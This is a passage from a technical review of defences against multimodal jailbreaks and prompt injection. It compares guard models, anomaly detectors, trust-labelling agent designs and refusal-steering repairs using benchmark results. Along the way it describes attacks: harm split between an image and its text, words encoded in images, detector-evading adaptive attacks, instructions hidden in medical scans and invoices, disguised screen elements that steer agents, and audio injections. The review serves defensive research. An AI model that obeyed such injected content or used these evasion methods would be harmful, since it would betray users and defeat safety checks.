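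Separate guards block a larger share of harmless pairs when inputs are more varied. Suppose there are 100 photos and 100 requests, and each photo is harmful with exactly one request and each request with exactly one photo. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs are harmful. To stop them all, the guards must ban the photo or the request in each harmful pair, which takes 100 bans. Banning 50 photos and 50 requests blocks the fewest pairs, but it still leaves only 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the guards would block about 75% of the harmless pairs.

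The guards could instead pass descriptions of their inputs to a final step that compares them. That would solve the problem, but the final step would then be a joint check.

Real inputs are rarely this evenly balanced. A photo taken from the edge of a roof is a mild warning sign whatever the user writes, so a separate check can do better than chance. But it will still either miss some dangerous requests or block some harmless holiday photos.

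### What separate checks still catch

Many attacks contain something harmful in a single input. In *COMIC*, Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases. A text filter can catch an openly harmful request paired with an innocent image, and an image filter can catch an openly harmful image paired with an innocent request. The third case, compositional harm, gets past both filters.

Guards catch most content that is harmful on its own, except video. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guards. On average, they flagged 86% of harmful requests sent as text, 90% of those sent as audio and 89% of those sent as images, but only 42% of those sent as video.

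Separate checks also have practical advantages. Each guard can be small, the guards can run at the same time, and developers can replace one without retraining the others. They are easy to audit, since a reviewer can see which input caused a block. But running them before a joint check wouldn't save much computing, because most requests are harmless and would pass, so the joint check would still have to run on nearly all of them.

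### Comparing predictions with and without each input

FlowGuard, the defence from Yeon and colleagues, checks how image and text together affect the model's answer. It runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request to describe it, and with the image and text together. Each time it records the probability of every possible first token of the answer. Call these three distributions $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_m$. FlowGuard summarises them in four numbers:

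$$U_v = \mathrm{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_t), \qquad U_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_m)$$

$U_v$ is large when adding the image greatly changes the model's prediction from the text alone, and $U_t$ is large when adding the text greatly changes its prediction from the image alone. $R$ is high when the image and the text separately lead to similar predictions. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the text alone leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the first token, the image alone leaves 5, and both together leave 2, then $S$ is +2. If both together leave 4.5 bits, $S$ is −0.5, because the model is less certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with only one.

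These are only stand-ins for the quantities in partial information decomposition, which are too hard to compute exactly for a large model.

The last component is an isolation forest, an algorithm that learns what normal data looks like. It splits the data at random until each point is separate from the rest, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. Yeon and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ordinary questions about photos and no attacks, although about 2,000 questions were enough.

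FlowGuard detects unusual predictions, which may or may not be harmful, because entropy and divergence don't depend on which token has which probability. If "Sure" and "Sorry" swapped places in all three distributions, the four numbers would stay the same.

In the fire-and-blizzard example, suppose a model is undecided between "Sure" and "Sorry" when it sees only one input, but always makes the right choice when it sees both. All four numbers then equal 1 for every pair, so FlowGuard can't distinguish harmful pairs from harmless ones. It works only if real attacks disturb the model's predictions in ways that ordinary requests don't.

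In the experiments, separate checks usually caught combined attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSU, a dataset that includes harm spread across image and text. Llama Guard 4 is a guard model that reads both inputs together.

| Type of attack | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain harmful request) | 36.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
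| Image and text perturbed together | 93.8 | 28.4 | 8.4 |
| Harmful words encoded with colours | 92.5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Perturbed image with generic text | 84.2 | 25.1 | 8.9 |

FlowGuard's advantage was against attacks that use the image. Llama Guard 4 was better at stopping text-only jailbreaks on MM-SafetyBench. For example, attacks that fill the prompt with fake dialogue succeeded 8.5% of the time against Llama Guard 4, compared with 14.2% against FlowGuard.

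FlowGuard gave a randomly chosen attack a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless request 94.2% of the time on average, and at least 90% of the time for every type of attack. Another comparison in the paper gives lower figures for the same three datasets, between 87.8% and 91.5%.

FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, that is about 24 false alarms for every attack. On harmless questions that sound sensitive, the model's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.5% with FlowGuard and to 74.8% with Llama Guard 4. Comparing the harmful and harmless pairs in VLSU would test combined harm more directly. Yeon and colleagues list the harmless pairs among their test data but don't report a separate false alarm rate for them.

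FlowGuard needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not its parameters or hidden states. The company running a model has these probabilities, and some commercial services give customers part of them. When FlowGuard had probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1-mini, an average of 10.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 9% for LLaVA with full probabilities. Its three runs added about 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4.

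### An attacker who knows about FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tried to produce a harmful answer while keeping FlowGuard's four numbers close to their average for harmless requests. The table shows the results as the attacker gave more weight to staying hidden. The success rate is for the attack before FlowGuard blocks anything. FlowGuard flags scores above 0.5.

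| Weight on staying hidden | Attack success | Average anomaly score | Attack scored above harmless request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.5% | 0.82 | 96.2% |
| Low | 88.2% | 0.76 | 91.8% |
| Medium | 42.1% | 0.61 | 78.1% |
| High | 6.8% | 0.48 | 51.8% |

When the attack became hard to detect, it usually failed. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between success and stealth.

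The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The third row shows only that the average attack was above the threshold. Some attacks may have fallen below it and still produced harmful answers, but the paper doesn't report how many did both. The weight on staying hidden also rises tenfold between the last two rows, and the best setting for an attacker could lie between them. This attacker tried to match the average harmless request, but an attack only needs to fall just inside the range that FlowGuard accepts.

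In another test, the researchers optimised the image and the text separately to make the model begin its answer with the same compliant wording. This attack might have fooled a check that looks only at whether the two inputs agree. It succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. Both inputs favoured the same first word, but the probabilities of the other words still looked abnormal, and the average value of $S$ fell from +0.42 to −0.31.

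### Teaching a guard what harmful combinations look like

A guard model can also learn from examples of combined harm, but such examples are scarce. Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, addressed this by generating examples automatically across 14 areas of harm. They paired harmful written requests with related but harmless photos, then trained a language model to rewrite the text. It earned rewards for three things:

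- A text-only guard rates the new wording as safe.
- The wording and photo together still mean the same as the original request.
- The wording repeats as little as possible of what the photo shows.

The first reward selects for cases that a separate text check would miss, and the photos are harmless by design. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs, along with more obvious attacks and ordinary questions about photos. They report that the resulting guard, CrossGuard, outperformed existing defences against both obvious and combined attacks and remained useful on harmless requests.

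The choice of harmless examples matters for this kind of training. In the fire-and-blizzard case, the training data must include each request in both a harmful and a harmless pair, or the guard can learn to judge the request alone. If the harmless examples are ordinary questions about photos, they probably sound quite different from the disguised harmful requests. The guard could then partly learn to recognise the style of the model that rewrote those requests, which a human attacker wouldn't share. Adding harmless pairs with the same wording as the harmful ones would reduce that risk.

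### Working out what "this" refers to

COMIC checks the particular action that a user wants the model to perform on a particular part of an image. A request such as "translate the boxed text" reveals little until the system finds the box. The process has five steps:

1. Fixed rules identify the operation, such as translating or summarising, and what kind of thing it refers to, such as highlighted text or a numbered step. If the request doesn't refer to part of the image, an ordinary safety check handles it.
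2. A text reader and an object detector list the parts of the image that the request could mean.
3. The system scores how well each part fits the request and keeps the best five.
4. It estimates the risk of carrying out the operation on each of the five, and uses the highest estimate as the risk of the whole request.
5. It forwards the request only if that risk is low and the evidence is clear enough. Blurred text or several equally likely targets can therefore lead to a block.

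Taking the highest risk prevents harmless content in a crowded screenshot from diluting the risk of one dangerous line. DefenSee also checks the image and text together, but doesn't first find the part of the image that the request refers to.

Oaphy and colleagues tested COMIC with four older open models. On 500 examples of FigStep, an attack that shows harmful instructions as text in an image, COMIC cut the success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 58.58% to 0.08%. One success in 500 would be 0.2%, so 0.08% can't be a simple count from one run. The result is also weak evidence about synergistic harm, because an image filter that reads text could in principle catch many of these attacks alone. On a more varied set of 150 attacks, between 2.7% and 3.2% succeeded. Another defence, Immune, did slightly better on two of the four models.

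The paper reports how well the protected models answer ordinary questions, but not a false alarm rate. MiniGPT-4's score rose from 20.0 to 24.9 with COMIC. A gate that only forwards or blocks requests shouldn't improve a model's answers, so something else probably differed between the runs. That difference could also hide a drop in score caused by false alarms. The added delay was small, about 0.24 seconds for LLaVA-1.5.

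COMIC can miss small or stylised text. It also judges each part of an image separately, which recreates the original problem within one image. Harm spread over several innocent-looking parts may not raise the risk score of any of them. Oaphy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave adaptive attackers to future work.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Omni-UBench compares joint guards on the same data, which combines 183,977 examples from 37 sources. It includes both dedicated guards and general models asked to judge safety. The table shows four of its tests for six of the models. The first uses the cases of compositional harm from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*. The others contain only harmless material, so every flag is a false alarm. In the "suspicious wording" test, a harmless image comes with a phrase typical of jailbreaks, such as an instruction to list the steps of the activity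 shown. In the last test, a blank picture replaces the original image. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | Combined harm missed | False alarms: ordinary image questions | False alarms: suspicious wording | False alarms: blank image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 42 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, fine-tuned as a guard | 51 | 0 | 47 | 49 |
| MultiGuard | 49 | 0 | 84 | 79 |
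| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 27 | 21 | 74 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 92 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The 15 models missed an average of 61% of the combined harm. Access to both inputs is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for catching this harm, because a guard also has to interpret what the inputs mean together.

A low miss rate can also be misleading. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B missed the fewest cases in the table, but it flagged 73% of the harmful combinations and 74% of the harmless images with suspicious wording. This suggests that much of its apparent success came from flagging many inputs. It doesn't prove that the model flagged inputs at random, because the two sets differ in other ways. OmniGuard-7B raised very few false alarms but detected almost no combined harm. Gemini and MiMo had the best balance between missed cases and false alarms, although neither is a dedicated guard.

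Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni led to the same trade-off. Its detection of combined harm rose from 37% to 49%, but its false alarms on suspicious wording rose from 25% to 47%.

An attack isn't hard to detect just because it uses several modalities. In tests where one of the inputs usually contained a harmful phrase, the guards flagged 83% of requests that combined text with an image and 89% of those that also included audio. Their detection rate fell sharply when the inputs were harmful only in combination.

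### When the guard can't decode what the model can

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared 13 external defences for GPT-4o in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, addressed the request and gave enough detail. The table shows success rates for two attacks, one that splits a harmful intention between image and text and another that encodes the harmful words inside an image.

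| Defence | What it checks | Split intention | Encoded words |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 12.87% | 56.60% |
| LlavaGuard | Input | 12.13% | 56.27% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Input | 3.00% | 55.60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input | 1.27% | 55.67% |
| QGuard | Input | 1.13% | 0.13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 7.60% | 19.93% |
| MLLM-Protector | Answer | 3.73% | 0.27% |

Llama Guard 4 stopped about nine in ten of the split attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of the encoded ones. GPT-4o could evidently recover the hidden words, while the guard apparently couldn't. A guard that is less capable than the model it protects will have this weakness even if it receives every input. In Omni-UBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged more than 90% of attacks of this kind, compared with 9% for OmniGuard-7B.

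QGuard's near-perfect result is harder to interpret because Jia and colleagues don't list false alarm rates beside it. QGuard may have detected the harmful meaning of the encoded requests, or it may reject any request that looks unusual. The attack's success also depends heavily on the protected model. With no external defence, the split attack succeeded 0.53% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 5.13% against GPT-5 and 30.60% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models now have successors.

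Neither benchmark establishes how these guards would perform against an attacker who has studied them. Wang and colleagues took their attacks from existing datasets, so the attacks were not designed to defeat these particular guards.

Checking the answer avoids the decoding problem, because the model has usually written out the harmful content in plain words by then. But an answer can be harmful only in context. If the user's photo shows a blizzard, a guard that checks only the answer would not detect the danger in a message about the benefits of a long walk.

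## Does it help to deny images and audio the authority to give instructions?

In a jailbreak the attacker is usually the user, but in a prompt injection the user is honest and a photo, screenshot or recording carries someone else's instructions. Those instructions may not look harmful. For example, a line on an invoice giving new bank details is dangerous only if someone other than the supplier wrote it. Guard models that look for harmful content, and training a model to refuse harmful requests, help only when the injected instruction looks harmful.

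Another approach is to treat everything in the photo as information and never as a command. Developers can tell the model to do this, but then the model under attack has to enforce the rule. Stronger designs enforce it with software outside the model.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured what happens without such a design. They asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They also added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

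| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The study included 594 attacks, but they all reused the same 18 cases, so it is better evidence that the attack works than of how often it would work in a hospital. Faint or tiny text that a doctor could easily overlook was about as effective as obvious text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models.

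The researchers also tried using a second copy of the model as a supervisor, which saw the image and the first copy's answer and was told to look for malicious content. This didn't protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, perhaps because the supervisor read the same injected instruction. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't protect the other three.

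Developers have since replaced all four models, but a later study of surgical video found the same problem. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that misleading text shown throughout a clip cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models they tested, from 80% to 50%.

### One model reads and another acts

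The supervisor in the cancer study had to read the image to do its job. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work differently, in what is known as the dual-LLM pattern. One model reads untrusted material but can't act, while another plans and acts but never reads that material. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels that record where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels matter because separating the models protects the choice of action but not the data that the action uses, which an attacker can still corrupt.

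Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electrician's invoice in a photo if it is for less than £300. A system like CaMeL could handle the request as follows:

1. The planner sees the user's request but not the photo. It writes a short program that gets the amount and account number from the photo, checks them and makes the payment.
2. The reader sees the photo and supplies those two values. It has no access to the bank account, email or any other tool.
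3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels both values as coming from the photo.
4. Before the payment, a fixed rule checks the values and their labels. It accepts an account number from a photo only if it matches the electrician's entry in the user's saved payees. It accepts an amount from a photo if it is below the user's limit.

If an attacker adds a line to the invoice telling the assistant to forward the user's contacts, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending email. A false account number fails the check in step 4. But if the attacker changes the amount from £180 to £280, the payment goes through.

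Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, express the requirement for such a system as an equation. Let $o^T$ be the trusted part of what the system observes and $o^U$ the untrusted part. The next action $a$ must satisfy

$$a = f\big(o^T, g(o^U)\big)$$

where $g$ determines which values the system extracts from the untrusted part and $f$ determines how it may use them. The system must fix both functions before it reads $o^U$. In the invoice example, $g$ extracts an amount and an account number, and $f$ can only use them to make or refuse one payment. The photo can change the two values, but not what the system does with them.

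### Why the label must survive conversion to text

Once the reader has transcribed the invoice, the account number is text. If the label was attached only to the image file, the number would look the same as one the user had typed. A caption can pass on an injected instruction in the same way.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, call this "cross-modal trust laundering". In their scenario, the logo in an email signature contains text that people can't see. One software agent decodes it and passes the result to other agents, which treat it as ordinary text. Their defence attaches a label at the moment of decoding. If a tool $t$ produces an output from a set of inputs $I$, the output is untrusted exactly when

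$$t \in D \quad \text{or} \quad \text{some input } i \in I \text{ is untrusted}$$

where $D$ is the set of tools that decode content, including those that read text in images. A cryptographic signature prevents other agents from altering the label, and the software that connects agents to tools keeps its own record of where everything came from.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions. Without a defence, all 24 caused a data leak. With a keyword filter, 62.5% did, and with the labels, none did. The labels also blocked a third of legitimate tasks until the researchers added a controlled way to approve decoded content. The designers built this small test themselves, but it shows why a defence based on origin doesn't need to recognise malicious wording.

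Trust labels are harder to maintain when a model rewrites its inputs. If a model reads a photo and the user's request together, every word of its answer may depend on both, so the system can't safely mark any part of the answer as trusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating everything derived from untrusted material as untrusted could prevent much useful work.

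Tracing the influence afterwards is also difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well two systems detected untrusted information reaching a sensitive action. FIDES, which uses labels, had an F1 score of 0.522 out of 1, compared with 0.928 for the paper's own system, NeuroTaint. However, the researchers designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. NeuroTaint also works from records of what an agent has already done, so it can't block an attack in progress.

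### Agents that work from screenshots

For agents that use text-based tools, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than filtering or prompting defences, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The drop is larger for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. A planner without access to the screen can't take its contents into account, and a screenshot can show a trusted button right beside a stranger's comment.

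In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did not let the planner see the screen. The planner has to write a program in advance that covers whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's text-based tasks. The paper says the system, CaMeL-CUA, retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

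Later systems let the planner see the trusted parts of the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides reviews, comments and other untrusted regions, including images, behind labelled placeholders. The planner can ask a separate reader about a hidden region, but the reader can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the attacks in the paper's test succeeded, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. The method depends on untrusted regions being labelled correctly, and the main experiments assume the website's owner provides these labels.

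*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, a system that starts with the whole screen covered and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It also lets the planner use an untrusted value after checking it against an independent source, such as the user's contacts. The table compares SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an undefended agent, all using Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs. All figures are percentages.

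| Test | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent can ignore the untrusted text | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| Attack poses as a step in the task | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Attack replaces a value the task needs | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| No attack, desktop tasks | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
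| No attack, web tasks | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against either defence. SA-CUA completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent in the tests with attacks, but only about half as many in the tests without them. The tests without attacks are probably a better guide to how much SA-CUA would reduce task completion in everyday use, because Seip and colleagues developed their checks using the attack tasks. Many of the tasks without attacks required the agent to act on information it couldn't verify.

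Covering the screen by default also hides much that is safe. On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, but it covered 62% or 77% of trusted elements, depending on the model that wrote the rules. On the 115 screens that showed web pages, the automatic version of Nikolić and colleagues' method covered about 5% of trusted elements but left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text visible. In Nikolić and colleagues' own test on three websites, it missed at most about 10.5% of untrusted content, but they counted types of element, not individual ones, and defined "untrusted" more narrowly.

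Choudhary and colleagues report a much smaller loss of performance. Their system, Secure-CUA, completed 53.55% of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. It took about three times as long as the undefended agent. The loss is probably small partly because Secure-CUA can copy untrusted text into a place the planner has already chosen, such as a product description, without the planner reading the text or anyone verifying it. The researchers wrote the trust labels by hand. They didn't measure how Secure-CUA performs under attack, so the claim that it is secure depends on their proof and on the accuracy of those labels.

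An undefended model may already resist many attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks on commercial models with their normal safety classifiers. None succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which also completed all ten tasks, and two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. However, ten attempts can't rule out a substantial success rate, since even if one attack in four worked, all ten would fail about 6% of the time.

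### False facts still pass

These designs stop an attacker from adding an action to the plan, but not from giving the reader false information. Suppose a hospital's planner uses the reader to check whether a scan shows a tumour, and accepts only "yes" or "no". If hidden text in the scan makes the reader output "no" when there is a tumour, the system misses it even though it follows its plan correctly.

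False information can mislead a model even when it isn't phrased as a command. Zhang and colleagues added text to surgical videos that stated whether there was bleeding. When the text falsely said there was none, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding fell from 100% to 77%. When it falsely reported bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%.

Social bias could pass through in the same way, even without an attacker. If a planner asks the reader which of two students looks more suitable for a course, the reader's answer can reflect the students' appearance. None of these evaluations measured this effect.

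False information in screenshots can also determine where an agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The planner had included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement without departing from its plan. The researchers call this branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code or asking another model didn't reliably prevent it.

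Choudhary and colleagues also attacked the step in which CaMeL-CUA locates a button. The plan was to upvote a particular post, but in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post. So CaMeL-CUA's perfect record in Seip and colleagues' tests doesn't mean it resists every attack. Secure-CUA addresses this weakness by covering untrusted regions before it looks for the button.

Some false information is easier to contain. If the system reads each product review separately, a malicious review can't change how it interprets the others. With 100 ratings from 1 to 5, corrupting one can move the average by at most 0.04. But when the answer depends on a single source, the system needs an independent way to check it. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition that only the seller's description mentions. The system could ask the user to confirm every such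 value, but people who receive too many requests may start approving them without looking.

### Trust and modality don't always match

A ban on instructions in images would suit a clinic where doctors type their requests and the scans come from elsewhere. But it would not stop an attack in a malicious email, which is text, and it would prevent the assistant from carrying out a handwritten to-do list that the user had photographed for it. The designs above separate information by source, which sometimes matches modality, but a single screenshot can contain both trusted and untrusted material. Seip and colleagues' system asks the user to clarify requests such as "follow the instructions on screen", because an attacker could have written those instructions.

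A voice assistant receives the user's commands as audio, and its microphone can record an attacker's commands along with them. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 audio agents with malicious instructions played while the user was speaking. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 69.10% of the time on average. A defence that separated the overlapping sounds and checked them for consistency stopped more attacks than written warnings did, but it raised more false alarms when several people were talking.

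## Can safety be repaired inside a joint model instead?

Segregation limits what a joint model reads or which inputs it takes instructions from. The alternative is to keep the inputs together and make the model refuse harmful requests in any modality. Refusal seems to use much the same internal direction for every modality, so a repair may only have to make the existing refusal more reliable, rather than train the model from scratch to refuse harmful requests in images or speech.

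### Adding the refusal signal back

The refusal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B shrinks when a request combines modalities. OmniSteer, which Wang and colleagues introduced with AdvBench-Omni in February 2026, adds the missing signal back in four steps:

1. The researchers start with the refusal vector $v_i$ that they estimated for each kind of input.
2. They extract the direction that these vectors share.
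3. They train a small network, called an adapter, at each chosen layer. It reads the hidden state and decides how much of the shared direction to add.
4. When a request arrives, the adapters adjust the hidden states as the model processes it.

The second step uses singular value decomposition, which finds the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_i (u \cdot v_i)^2$$

For example, if two modalities had the refusal vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shared direction would be (1, 0). The part on which they disagree drops out. With $u_l$ as the shared direction at layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ as the adapter's output, the adjustment is

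$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha_l u_l$$

The adapters are necessary because no fixed strength suits every request. Wang and colleagues added the shared direction to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at one strength for all requests. The table shows the results, averaged over three combinations of text with another modality.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% |
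| 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% |

The shared direction was only slightly better than the refusal vector from text alone. With the text vector at the lowest strength, the model refused 91.9% of harmful requests and accepted the same 93.7% of harmless ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from strengthening refusal rather than from finding a better direction for it.

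Wang and colleagues trained the adapters on about 5,000 examples of text, speech, text with images and text with video. The training penalises an adapter if a harmful request ends up too low along the refusal direction or a benign one too high. It also penalises large adjustments.

Across Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6, OmniSteer raised the average refusal rate on eight datasets from 69.9% to 91.2%. The average share of harmless requests that the models accepted fell from 85.9% to 83.2%. Some individual changes were much larger, with Qwen's acceptance of harmless spoken requests falling from 86.0% to 76.0%.

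The repair also worked unevenly on inputs with three modalities. On Omni-SafetyBench, which supplied no training data, Qwen refused nearly every harmful request after the repair. MiniCPM refused only 40.9% of harmful requests that combined text, images and audio, up from 25.5% before the repair. For requests with video instead of images, its refusal rate fell from 58.4% before the repair to 54.9% after it.

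A written reminder to respond responsibly, placed around the user's request, achieved an average refusal rate of 85.2% without changing the model's internals. However, it cut Baichuan's accuracy on OmniBench, a test of ordinary questions about images and sounds, from 31.2% to 17.3%, while OmniSteer cut it only to 29.2%. OmniSteer's main advantage over the reminder may therefore be that it harms ordinary performance less.

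### Removing the drift

Guo and colleagues proposed a different repair, ReGap, in May 2026. Instead of adding a refusal signal, it subtracts part of the drift that moves image and audio requests away from their written versions. Subtracting the same amount from every input improves safety, but too much of it removes information that the model needs for ordinary tasks. ReGap therefore tests each input first:

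1. The model processes the request normally up to a chosen layer, and ReGap records its position along the refusal direction.
2. The model processes it again with a small part of the drift removed from the earlier layers.
3. ReGap measures how far this moved the request towards refusal.
4. If the movement exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies a stronger correction to the whole input. Otherwise it applies a weaker one, and the model then writes its answer as usual.

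The measurement in the third step is

$$S^l(x) = \frac{\tilde h^l(x) \cdot r^l - h_0^l(x) \cdot r^l}{\lVert r^l \rVert}$$

where $h_0^l$ is the original hidden state, $\tilde h^l$ is the state after the small correction and $r^l$ is the refusal direction. Because the drift direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction, any movement must come from how later layers process the corrected input. The movement separates harmful requests from benign ones, and it was largest for harmful requests that the model had originally obeyed.

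The table shows attack success rates on two safety benchmarks and accuracy on OmniBench, all as percentages.

| Model | Omni-SafetyBench, before → after | MM-SafetyBench, before → after | OmniBench accuracy, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7 → 20.8 | 76.8 → 14.2 | 32.4 → 34.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.1 → 27.8 | 69.8 → 65.4 | 47.8 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 54.5 → 27.5 | 58.1 → 36.3 | 48.8 → 49.6 |

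ReGap's benefit varied greatly by model. On MM-SafetyBench, it stopped most of the previously successful attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but few of those on MiniCPM. Almost half of the image requests that Qwen3-Omni understood still succeeded.

For audio inputs to MiniCPM, the paper lists the stronger correction as 0.00, which would leave harmful requests unchanged. Yet the success rate of audio-only requests fell from 57.6% to 14.2%, so either the listed setting is wrong or something else caused the drop.

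Adding the refusal direction at a fixed strength stopped more attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, cutting the average success rate on Omni-SafetyBench to 3.3%, but it also cut OmniBench accuracy to 15.0%. ReGap avoided that loss. However, its ordinary tests cover topics such as music and academic subjects, so they don't show how often ReGap makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Guo and colleagues also tested ShiftDC, an earlier repair that compares each input with a text version, using captions or audio descriptions where necessary, and corrects only the part of the shift that runs along the refusal direction. On inputs that combined all the modalities, attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B succeeded 0.2% of the time with ShiftDC and 25.8% with ReGap. But ShiftDC cut the model's accuracy on an audio test from 66.0% to 3.2%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to unstable or meaningless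 output.

OmniSteer and ReGap need access to a model's hidden states and the ability to change them. The company that runs a closed commercial model can therefore add them, but an outside customer can't. ReGap's extra processing raised the average time per request from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. On Qwen3-Omni the time fell from 6.07 to 3.90 seconds, probably because refusals were shorter than the answers they replaced.

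### Steering the answer as the model writes it

*SafeSteer*, also from May 2026, presents a repair that acts mainly while the model is writing. A probe scores how harmful a hidden state looks. If the probe classifies a request as harmful, SafeSteer first adjusts the request's hidden state using the average difference between harmful requests in pictures and in text. Then, for the first few tokens of the answer, it computes the hidden state that each of the most likely candidates would lead to, and favours those that the probe rates as safer. Early tokens matter most because a model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse.

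The adjustment is meant to give image requests the stronger refusals that text receives. But the printed formula adds the shift from text to images, which would move a request further from text. This may be a sign error. The probe alone provides much of the benefit. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacks using generated pictures succeeded 23.04% of the time with neither component, 3.11% with only the probe and 2.16% with both.

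The paper compares SafeSteer with *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, which replaces an image with a caption after the model flags its own answer as harmful. Both methods are tested on the same models, so the results directly compare internal repair with conversion to text. The first two columns show attack success rates, the third shows how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last shows its MM-Vet score.

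| Model and defence | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Harmless requests refused | MM-Vet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 42.80 | 37.62 | 15.77 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, caption | 25.40 | 26.59 | 16.67 | 27.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SafeSteer | 23.40 | 30.37 | 13.98 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, none | 35.20 | 15.13 | 21.33 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, caption | 25.40 | 12.65 | 21.33 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer | 1.80 | 1.75 | 15.41 | 52.2 |
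| Qwen3-VL, none | 12.60 | 2.73 | 22.22 | 46.6 |
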